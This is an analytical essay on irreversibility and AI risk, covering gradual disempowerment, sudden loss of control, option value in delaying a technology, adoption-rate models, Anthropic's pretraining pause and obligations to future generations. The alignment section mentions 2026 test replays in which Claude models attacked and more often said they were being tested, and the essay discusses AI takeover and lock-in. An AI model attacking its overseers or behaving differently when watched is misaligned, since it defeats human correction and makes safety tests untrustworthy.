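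### When institutions stop needing people

Displaced workers can win compensation only if someone still needs their votes or cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that leverage even if no AI system rebels and no one intends it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human wants because people steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting and striking, and because these systems cannot run without people. They think the second reason matters more, though it is hard to notice because these systems have always needed people. Labor has received about 60 percent of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Firms have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an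 order or stand aside while a government falls.

AI that replaced human workers would weaken each of these ties. If a firm's AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, a strike no longer costs it much. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep the elites and the army loyal. Police and armies that relied on AI could also detect and break up a protest before it grew.

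Competition would keep this going even if many people disliked it. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind each other. People might then turn to the state for help against the market. But if the state supported them out of AI profits, it would no longer depend on them, so by relying on it they would lose political power as well as economic power.

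The harm may also be hard to see. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People would feel well off while they still had bargaining power, and would start to complain only when they had little left. If their leverage halved every five years, for example, a group that took a decade to object, as Lindblom's churchmen did to Sunday driving, would start with a quarter of the leverage it once had.

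The milder possible result is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but no longer decide anything important. They would be like the loser in Przeworski's model, who never wins but always receives a tolerable share. The harsher result would be absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot reliably get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

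A small group of rulers could benefit from the same change. In the earlier example, a winner who abolished elections had to leave the losers about 0.2 of the pie in every round, because rebellion was worth 2 to them. If automated police reduced the value of rebellion to 0.5, the ruler would have to leave them only 0.05. Death has also limited how long any ruler could hold power. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI able to do whatever people can do would remove this limit too, since it could store a set of goals exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, a state they called lock-in. Even if the damage done by a locked-in regime were physically repairable, people could not repair it, because they could not remove the regime.

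Jedlička mainly objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out resistance. In its scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people look on while they lose their influence. Jedlička thinks revolt is likely, citing the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the farm laborers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently.

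The objection is good for the early years, when workers still have leverage, but weaker later on. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they lived in an economy that could not do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change. Different national rules may slow the process in some places, but countries that keep people in charge will face competition from countries that don't. It is uncertain whether people will object strongly enough before their objections lose force, and there is no close historical parallel.

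*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how visible crises keep drawing money away from prevention. Public bodies in the simulation lose the experts who could question AI decisions, and below a certain level of expertise they can no longer afford to rebuild it. This happens after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if the state adds safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These figures come from one author's modelling assumptions and no data support them, so they should not be treated as forecasts. If they were right, voters would have about four or five elections in which to act, or up to nine with the safeguards.

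### Alignment on the first critical try

Gradual loss would leave some time for correction, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a more sudden failure would leave none. Both work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's actions fit human interests. According to the book summary in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, they concluded that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

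Their argument depends heavily on irreversibility. Developers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. Sooner or later somebody will run a system that is strong enough, and the method has to work the first time, because nobody will be able to fix it after a failure. Yudkowsky had called this the "first critical try" in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022). Alignment might well be solvable, he wrote, if researchers had a hundred years and could keep trying. Researchers normally learn by trial and error, which requires them to survive their mistakes. He gave the example that for decades they used a complicated and fragile mathematical function in neural networks, until they discovered that a very simple one, which turns negative numbers into zero, worked much better.

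One reviewer, Collier, replied that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this. Continuous progress means that developers will see many failures in weaker systems first, as they did in 2026. But there will still be a first system that could win a conflict with humanity, so what matters is how much developers can learn about it from the failures of weaker systems. The 2026 replays give mixed evidence. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can learn from mistakes. It also found that the newer models more often said they were being tested, so good behavior in a test may be a poorer guide to behavior outside one.

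Critics have mostly attacked the book's certainty. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 percent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their own work will destroy the world.

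These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but they do less to weaken the point about correction, which would still hold if the chance were 5 percent. A company whose product has a 5 percent chance of failing can wait for the failure and then repair it, unless the failure leaves no one able to repair it.

A sudden loss of control over AI would not necessarily kill everyone. Survivors might keep some leverage if AI systems still needed people to run power stations or make chips, though a capable system would have strong reason to end that dependence. Extinction would leave no one to trace the cause, and it raises the question of who, if anyone, would have lost something.

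### Does slow change leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that AI will soon outpace people's ability to respond. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow spread of those products through firms and public bodies. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from accidents on real roads. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

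Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger depends more on how much power people give an AI system than on how capable it is. Developers can limit that power by giving a system access only to what its task requires, adding automatic stops, and making its actions reversible. On this view, people can keep correcting AI systems because they build the means of correction into each use, and slow adoption gives them years to do so.

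In 2026, AI methods improved faster than many forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, who tracks AI capabilities, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast for software tasks she had published in mid-January already looked much too low by early March. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* records that many experts who had doubted in 2025 that human-level AI would arrive soon suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

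Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because AI's effects depend on how it is used. Economic figures supported their argument at least until the spring of 2026. In May of that year, the two agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that American unemployment was still below 5 percent, economic growth was average, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate were gaining workers.

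The AI Futures Project argues that average AI use is the wrong measure, because a few eager users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces, could change everything. AI companies face few rules and adopt their own newest models immediately. In a survey of US government employees, 51 percent said they used AI at least several times a week. In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

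This reply is strong because the outcomes in the table depend on different people using AI. Mass job loss requires thousands of ordinary firms to reorganize, so slow diffusion protects against it. Entrenching a government requires only that its own army and police adopt AI, and a sudden loss of control could begin inside one company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to go through an organization's slow adoption process. Their evidence is therefore strongest for the harms that are easiest to repair.

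Gradual change does not always protect people, either. It gives them time to notice and respond, but in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it would also let their leverage decline without a crisis to alarm them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related objection that AI's effects may not resemble those of earlier technologies, even if they arrive gradually.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, as did Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist listed first on the report, told UN News in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A person can accept that statement and still think the slow scenario is more likely.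 But if AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, voters may have only one national election in which to influence what follows.

### What not building AI would cost

Refusing to build advanced AI could also cause irreversible losses. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of a debate held that January, reports the philosopher Max More's view that excessive caution causes existential harm of its own. People with incurable diseases may die before a cure that AI would have helped to find, and those deaths cannot be undone. AI might also help to prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If that catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, refusing AI could also lead to extinction.

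Usually, though, the losses are not symmetrical. If a country banned advanced AI for ten years and came to regret it, the published research would still exist, and so would most of the people who understand it. Patients' groups and technology companies would want the ban lifted, and they would have votes and money. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption program, and court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. The delay did harm, but its opponents were still there to reverse it. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could reverse the outcome. How much harm to accept for the sake of a delay is a separate question that depends on the odds.

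The difference shrinks if the ban is meant to be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments could enforce a permanent ban only by expanding their powers, first over published models and perhaps later over research and the movement of researchers. Officials could use these powers to protect their own position, which might make the ban politically irreversible. A ban that an elected legislature has to renew every few years does not carry the same risk, because voters can still remove the people who enforce it.

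## Keeping the choice open until more is known

A legislature that bans advanced AI for a few years and then votes again keeps the choice open, but patients and businesses go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Economists have a method for judging when such a delay is worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced it for decisions about the natural environment, and the economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

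### What a delay is worth

In the basic version, a landowner can develop a wild valley now or in a later period, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the valley in its natural state, but everyone will know more by the later period. An owner who only compares today's average benefits with average costs will develop too readily, because a valley left alone can still be developed later. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and it exists even for a decision maker who does not dislike risk and cares only about averages.

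Suppose a government must decide whether to let farmers use a soil microbe that an AI system has designed. With probability 0.9 the microbe is safe, and better harvests are worth 100. With probability 0.1 it will ruin farmland for good, a loss of 500. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

which looks like a reason to go ahead. But suppose that a year of greenhouse tests would show which case holds, and that missing a year of better harvests would cut the gain to 90. The government could then deploy the microbe only if it was safe, so waiting is worth

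0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

or about twice as much. Waiting gives up 9 in average gains and avoids an average loss of 50, which leaves the government 41 better off.

Let v be the value of deploying after the delay, here either 90 or −500. A government that decides before it learns v gets the larger of zero and the average of v, which is 31. A government that decides after it learns v gets the larger of zero and v in each case, which averages 81. The second figure can never be smaller than the first. Environmental economists call the difference of 50 the quasi-option value, while investment economists use "option value" for the net figure of 41. The OECD acknowledges in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that the names are confusing.

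The OECD says the value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A government certain that the microbe was safe would lose 10 by waiting.

If the harm is reversible, the answer can also change. Suppose farmers could kill the microbe and restore the soil at a cost of 20. Deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is more than 81. Trial and error is the better choice as long as the repair costs less than 90. Lindblom's officials are usually in this position, because most of their mistakes cost less to repair than a general habit of delay would.

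Waiting is also the worse choice if the government learns nothing from it, because deploying the microbe a year later is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31, while deploying it now is worth 40. But the tests need not be perfect. If they would detect a dangerous microbe with probability q, waiting is worth 31 + 50q, which is more than 40 when q is above 0.18. The tests can be less reliable if the delay reduces the gain by less. If waiting cut the gain only from 100 to 99, tests with a 2 percent chance of detecting the danger would be enough.

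### How fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that once chatbots are established in secondary schools, it may be impossible to remove them even if they harm learning. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and each year without one lowers the estimated chance that one is coming.

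The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting where it could do the least damage, and to speed up only when a disaster looks unlikely. In a numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Twenty years without a disaster then lower the estimated risk to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

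A more promising technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its power. The faster growth it would bring also makes the distant future worth more relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less.

The result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a disaster would do more damage than the technology did good, and the summary of the journal version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) limits the claim about growth to cases of large damage. They accepted that faster adoption could be better if regulation could prevent misuse. They also warned of huge uncertainty about the quantities in the model, so the 40 and 60 years illustrate its logic and are not a timetable.

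They also assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors have adopted the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) replaces this assumption with a two-period model in which the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption. If nobody uses AI, nobody learns anything, and the government is in the same position as the one that got 31. Gans thinks many AI harms can be discovered only through use. For example, a laboratory test of a tutoring program on some students cannot show how teachers, examinations and students' motivation will adjust once everyone has one.

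Gans compared the best first-period rate of AI adoption with the rate that would be best if no one could learn more. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harms | They can reverse adoption | They cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
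| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

The top right entry is the least obvious, and the microbe can illustrate it. The government does not have to choose between all of the country's farmland and none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already found that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. Suppose the government releases the microbe on a share x of the land. If the microbe is dangerous, the government finds out with probability x and stops there, having lost that share of the land. If it sees no harm, it releases the microbe everywhere the next year. This policy is worth

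31 + 59x − 50x²

which is 31 if x is zero and 40 if x is one. It is highest, at about 48, if the government starts with 59 percent of the land. An optimistic government that would otherwise have released the microbe everywhere therefore holds some of it back.

If the chance of danger rises to 0.2, releasing the microbe everywhere at once is worth −20, so a government that could not learn would never use it. With learning by use, starting with 54 percent of the land is worth about 1. A pessimist therefore gains by taking a risk in order to find out, but the gain is small for a gamble with half the country's soil.

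Gans's argument is strongest for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs and misinformation. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general AI than the systems he models. His model assumes that someone always survives the first period and can respond to the bad news, which is reasonable for misinformation but not for extinction.

Both models concern how fast people should adopt a technology, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a pause in developing it would help most. A pause gives safety researchers time before the next, more dangerous AI model, but it also exposes people for longer to the existing ones. Early in takeoff, the period of rapid progress, the current model is not very dangerous, and a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.117. If developers also move research computing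 power into safety work, they learn about twice as fast, and the pause lowers the hazard by 0.255. These reductions shrink as takeoff continues. From about month 16, a further pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and safety research has little future risk left to reduce.

The result could reverse if stronger models made later safety research much more productive, and the paper allows for that. The dates come from a single benchmark scenario, so they are less reliable than the direction of the result. The result gives people who favor a pause a reason to want it soon, and it means a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may miss the period when a pause would help.

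### Counting only part of the loss

So far the government has counted all of the 500. Suppose instead that the microbe does its damage sixty years from now, when most of the victims will be people who are not yet born, and that the government counts only a tenth of their loss. Deploying now appears to be worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85

and waiting is still worth 81, so the government goes ahead. Neither the microbe nor the tests have changed. Counted in full, deploying is still worth 40, and the government has given up 41 by not waiting.

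The option has value only to someone who counts the loss. In this example, any decision maker who gives the loss less than 18 percent of its full weight will deploy the microbe. A government can fall below that threshold just by discounting future losses. At 4 percent a year, the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a loss sixty years away counts for about a tenth of its full size.

Acemoglu and Lensman found the same problem with private firms. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts the new technology earlier than is best for society, and the firms with the most harmful uses may be among the first. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They proposed a tax on each use equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores. For the microbe, the tax would be 0.1 × 450 = 45. This would reduce the value of deploying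 now from 85 to 40, so the decision maker would wait. Where officials know too little to set such a tax for each sector, they could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date.

Either policy needs an authority that counts the whole loss. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also concluded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks of AI well. But a government that counts only a tenth of the loss has no reason to set the tax at 45, and there is no higher authority to do so.

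Businesses already use option value to protect themselves. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. The irreversible loss in the model is the money spent on installation, so a firm could follow this advice without considering harm to anyone else. The paper also cites a warning from the management literature that a chain of decisions is an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a real decision still to make. Human extinction is not a limited loss, and future generations cannot decide when to exercise the option.

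The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by considering only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die eventually, and superintelligent AI might find ways to keep them alive much longer, so Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient whose illness would otherwise be fatal. From this standpoint, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of the calculation, the best plan is to move quickly toward the technology and pause briefly before using it fully. In the preface, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, which aims to minimize the risk to humanity as a whole, but set it aside because the text was getting too long. He adds that judging the best timing, all things considered, would require weighing other important factors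 too. His result does not refute the case for waiting, because it leaves out most of the people who would benefit from waiting.

### Technologies that people can correct

The calculation for the microbe assumed known odds, which officials seldom have. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

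Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies whose errors they could detect early and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. In his later work on scale, he favored small units that people can build quickly, without huge investment or special infrastructure. In the microbe example, he would spend less effort on estimating the 0.1 and more on bringing the cost of repair down from 500 toward 20. A University of Utah handout on Lindblom's article, *"Muddling Through"?*, similarly advises planners to enlarge their future options and to build points for review and change into every program.

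Nuclear energy shows how hard this is in practice. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, compared the industry's history in India, France and the United States, and concluded that a technology is reversible if people can stop its development and use and can undo its bad results. The second condition covers institutions as well as physical damage. A country that closes its reactors meets the first condition but fails the second because of the waste.

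The first condition can also be hard to meet. Bergen notes that nuclear programs tend to bring secrecy, central authority and decisions by technical experts, which make them harder for outsiders to challenge. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree that varies by country.

A company can switch off a model that it runs itself but not one whose weights are public. Whether the results can be undone depends on what people did with the model.

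Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse were more optimistic about dangerous technologies. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), they asked why the United States had avoided the worst outcomes from nuclear reactors, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering. They argued that regulators had combined trial and error with precautions. Trial and error alone would not have been enough, because some errors would have been unacceptable and others would have taken decades to show up. Officials started with protections strict enough for a bad case, tested the risks, watched for near misses, and then loosened or tightened the rules.

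Genetic engineering fits this pattern well. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, with stricter rules for experiments that looked more dangerous. After tests and experience gave little sign of harm, the agency relaxed the rules. For nuclear reactors, the main precaution was a strong containment building around the core. When part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and the industry changed how it trained operators. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building when it exploded in 1986, the year the book came out.

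In these cases, the precautions reduced a possible loss of 500 to a smaller one that people could survive and learn from. But people had to know what to contain. Biologists could make a good guess at how bacteria might escape from a laboratory. It is much less clear what would contain an AI system that can write software, persuade people and recognize when it is being tested.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has shown it to be harmless, because this also prevents people from discovering what would make them safer. A new drug may have side effects and still save more lives than it takes, and doctors find this out partly by using it. Wildavsky preferred building resilience to spending heavily on the particular dangers that people happen to predict. He accepted prevention where people understand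 a danger and know what to do about it.

The microbe example illustrates Wildavsky's point. Waiting one year is worth 81 because the tests end with an answer. If officials demand a certainty that no test can provide, they will wait forever and get nothing, when deploying the microbe on the first day would have been worth 40. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience to AI. Both arguments are persuasive where society can absorb the worst error, but they help little with a harm that destroys its capacity to cope.

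In a 1980 article in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Ian Lustick argued that the success of Lindblom's method of small steps depends on the kind of complexity that decision makers face. Small steps teach officials little if the effects stay invisible until the last step crosses a threshold. They also work badly when a problem cannot be divided into parts that people can handle separately.

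A trial on a tenth of the farmland shows how much this matters. Assume the trial will certainly reveal whether the microbe is safe. If a dangerous microbe stays in the trial fields, it destroys a tenth of the land, and starting small is worth 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9, nearly as much as the greenhouse tests. If a dangerous microbe spreads, it destroys all the land, and the value of starting small drops to 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 500 = 31.9. That is worse than releasing the microbe everywhere at once, because the government takes the full risk and delays most of the gain.

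### Staged release and Anthropic's six weeks

Releasing an AI model in stages lets developers test for harms before the full release. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November, and looked for misuse along the way. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommended more small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit them.

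Staged release suits harms that stay within the trial site. If one hospital had tried the sepsis tool described earlier and checked its alarms against which patients had sepsis, it could have spared other hospitals a faulty tool. Staged release is weaker for published weights, because even the first stage can't be undone. It also starts too late for a model that gets out of control inside the company that made it.

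AI companies can delay their own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow improvements in AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation and some voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees into safety-related projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

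*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both may be right, because a six-week pause can shrink a company's lead over its rivals but hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI if the company continues the rest of its research.

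Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that doing this throughout takeoff would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more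 accurate.

Two or three days is very little time to learn whether the next model is safe. But the public also loses very little from so short a delay, so it can be worthwhile even if little is learned. The change of staff may matter more than the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, moving resources into safety research more than doubles the value of an early month, but that result concerns computing power and a full pause, and Anthropic did not stop its other research. Better security also differs from the greenhouse tests because it lowers the chance of an irreversible theft rather than revealing whether a danger exists.

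Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about what others would do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause soon and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind.

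Suppose the microbe would spread across borders, and a neighboring country will release it this year with probability r. Waiting is then worth 81 − 50r. If the neighbor is certain to release it, waiting is worth only 31, so the government would do better to release the microbe itself, which is worth 40. Waiting is still the better choice as long as r is below 0.82, so even an unreliable agreement with the neighbor could be enough to justify it. The threshold would be lower if the neighbor's farmers also took over the market in the meantime. For a government that counts only a tenth of the loss, though, waiting is worth 81 − 5r, and it would release the microbe even if the neighbor was certain to keep a promise to wait.

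## How people not yet born differ from other losers

A government that counted only a tenth of the microbe's damage would meet little resistance, because most of the victims would not be born for decades. Many living people also lose in pluralist politics. The poor, children and foreigners have little money and few votes or none, and officials can ignore them for years. But they exist when officials decide, and they can make trouble afterwards. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that "the nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". The political scientist Setälä (2024) writes in *The Politics of Non-Existence* that future people have no agency, presence or voice, which she thinks makes them harder to represent than people affected by a decision in another country.

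### The correction cycle, sixty years late

Suppose a government releases the microbe this year and the soil fails in sixty years.

| Step | Poorly organized living people | People born after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears | While those who decided are still around | After most of them have died |
| Someone traces its cause | Victims can testify, if anyone will listen | Victims can investigate, but records and witnesses may be gone |
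| Those hurt organize | Slowly and with difficulty | Impossible before the release, possible after the soil fails |
| They gain leverage | Unrest, strikes, boycotts, lawsuits, allies | Over their own government, but not over the one that decided |
| The policy and its effects are reversed | If the harm is reversible | Only if it is still reversible sixty years later |

Living people with almost no power have used the means in the middle column. Enslaved people in Britain's colonies had no vote, and the sugar planters had allies in Parliament. But Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 that helped turn readers against the slave trade, and revolts made slavery more expensive to defend. Child workers from Philadelphia's textile mills marched toward President Theodore Roosevelt's summer home in 1903 to demand shorter hours. Roosevelt refused to see them,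 but a ten-year-old who objects to a law today can vote against its supporters in eight years.

Foreigners can protest too. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test burned and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The protests that followed in Japan and elsewhere added to the pressure for the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up atmospheric nuclear tests. The fallout also endangered people born much later, who could not protest or show anyone their injuries at the time.

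People alive when the soil fails will have votes, money and courts. They may organize more easily than the poor do today, because failing soil would affect almost everyone. But unlike the losers in Przeworski's model, they cannot restrain the people who made the decision. The Brundtland Report, the 1987 UN report on sustainable development, puts this bluntly, saying that the living act as they do "because we can get away with it" (quoted in Zwarthoed 2018, *Political Representation of Future Generations*).

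Zwarthoed also reports a reply by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, who argues that present decisions do not legally bind future people because every generation can amend the laws it inherits. This is true, but in Andrae's terms a revisable decision may still be irreversible. For example, a later ban on the microbe would not remove it from the soil.

Others could take up the cause of future people in advance, as the churchmen in Lindblom's highway story spoke up for a value that the planners had ignored. Setälä gives a reason to expect less sympathy for future people than for living victims, such as Equiano, whom abolitionists could introduce to their audiences. Future people have no names or faces, so others can describe their losses only in abstract and statistical terms, which seldom move anyone.

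### Why future people cannot return the favor

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce, people have limited concern for others, and they are roughly equal in power. Later writers called these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply.

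The political philosopher Brian Barry applied this test to later generations in his 1978 essay *Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations*. Hume's creatures could conceivably grow stronger, but the inequality between us and people who will live three centuries from now is permanent, because causes do not run backwards in time. If justice requires rough equality of power, we owe those people no justice. Barry took this as a reason to reject Hume's condition, since it would also exclude any living group too weak to fight back. His moral conclusion is convincing, but pluralist bargaining still works much as Hume described, since Lindblom's groups get concessions because they can withhold something.

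The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner described the resulting problem in *The Pure Intergenerational Problem* (2003). It arises when generations never overlap and each can, for example, use a cheap source of energy that gives it a benefit of 3 and does 5 of harm to the next generation. If all of them use it, the first generation gains 3 and every later one ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. Every generation after the first would prefer that nobody used it, but each cannot undo the damage from its predecessors and is 3 better off if it uses the energy too.

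Gardiner's case resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by cheating, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Two neighbors who dump waste on each other's land face this dilemma, but they can agree to stop because either can threaten to start again. In Gardiner's case, the second generation cannot punish the first. The first generation also has no selfish reason to join an agreement, because no generation came before it whose restraint could benefit it.

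Generations overlap, and the philosopher Joseph Heath has argued that this allows cooperation to extend across many of them. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath recalls a debate with consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They argued that such cooperation was impossible because later generations cannot repay earlier ones. He answered with a result from game theory in which people cooperate through indirect reciprocity, so the person who repays you need not be the person you helped. For example, workers support today's retired people and expect the next generation of workers to support them. In an earlier article, Heath pointed out that investing nothing for successors follows only in models where generations do not overlap.

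*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) illustrates the chain with a family. You are supposed to set aside 10,000 pounds for your nephew. If you spend the money, your daughter has less reason to look after you in old age and will save for her own old age instead. If buying care would cost you more than 10,000 pounds, you lose by cheating the nephew. He can in a sense punish you, even though your lives never overlap.

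This is a good answer to the claim that cooperation must stop where lives no longer overlap, and public pensions show that such chains exist. But the daughter has a reason to withdraw her care only because the missing money affects her. If you and she both enjoy cheap nuclear power and the waste leaks in three hundred years, she benefits just as you do. In principle, each generation could punish its parents for harming later people, expecting its own children to punish it if it didn't. But the mathematics equally allows a stable arrangement in which everyone pays pensions and nobody is punished for the waste.

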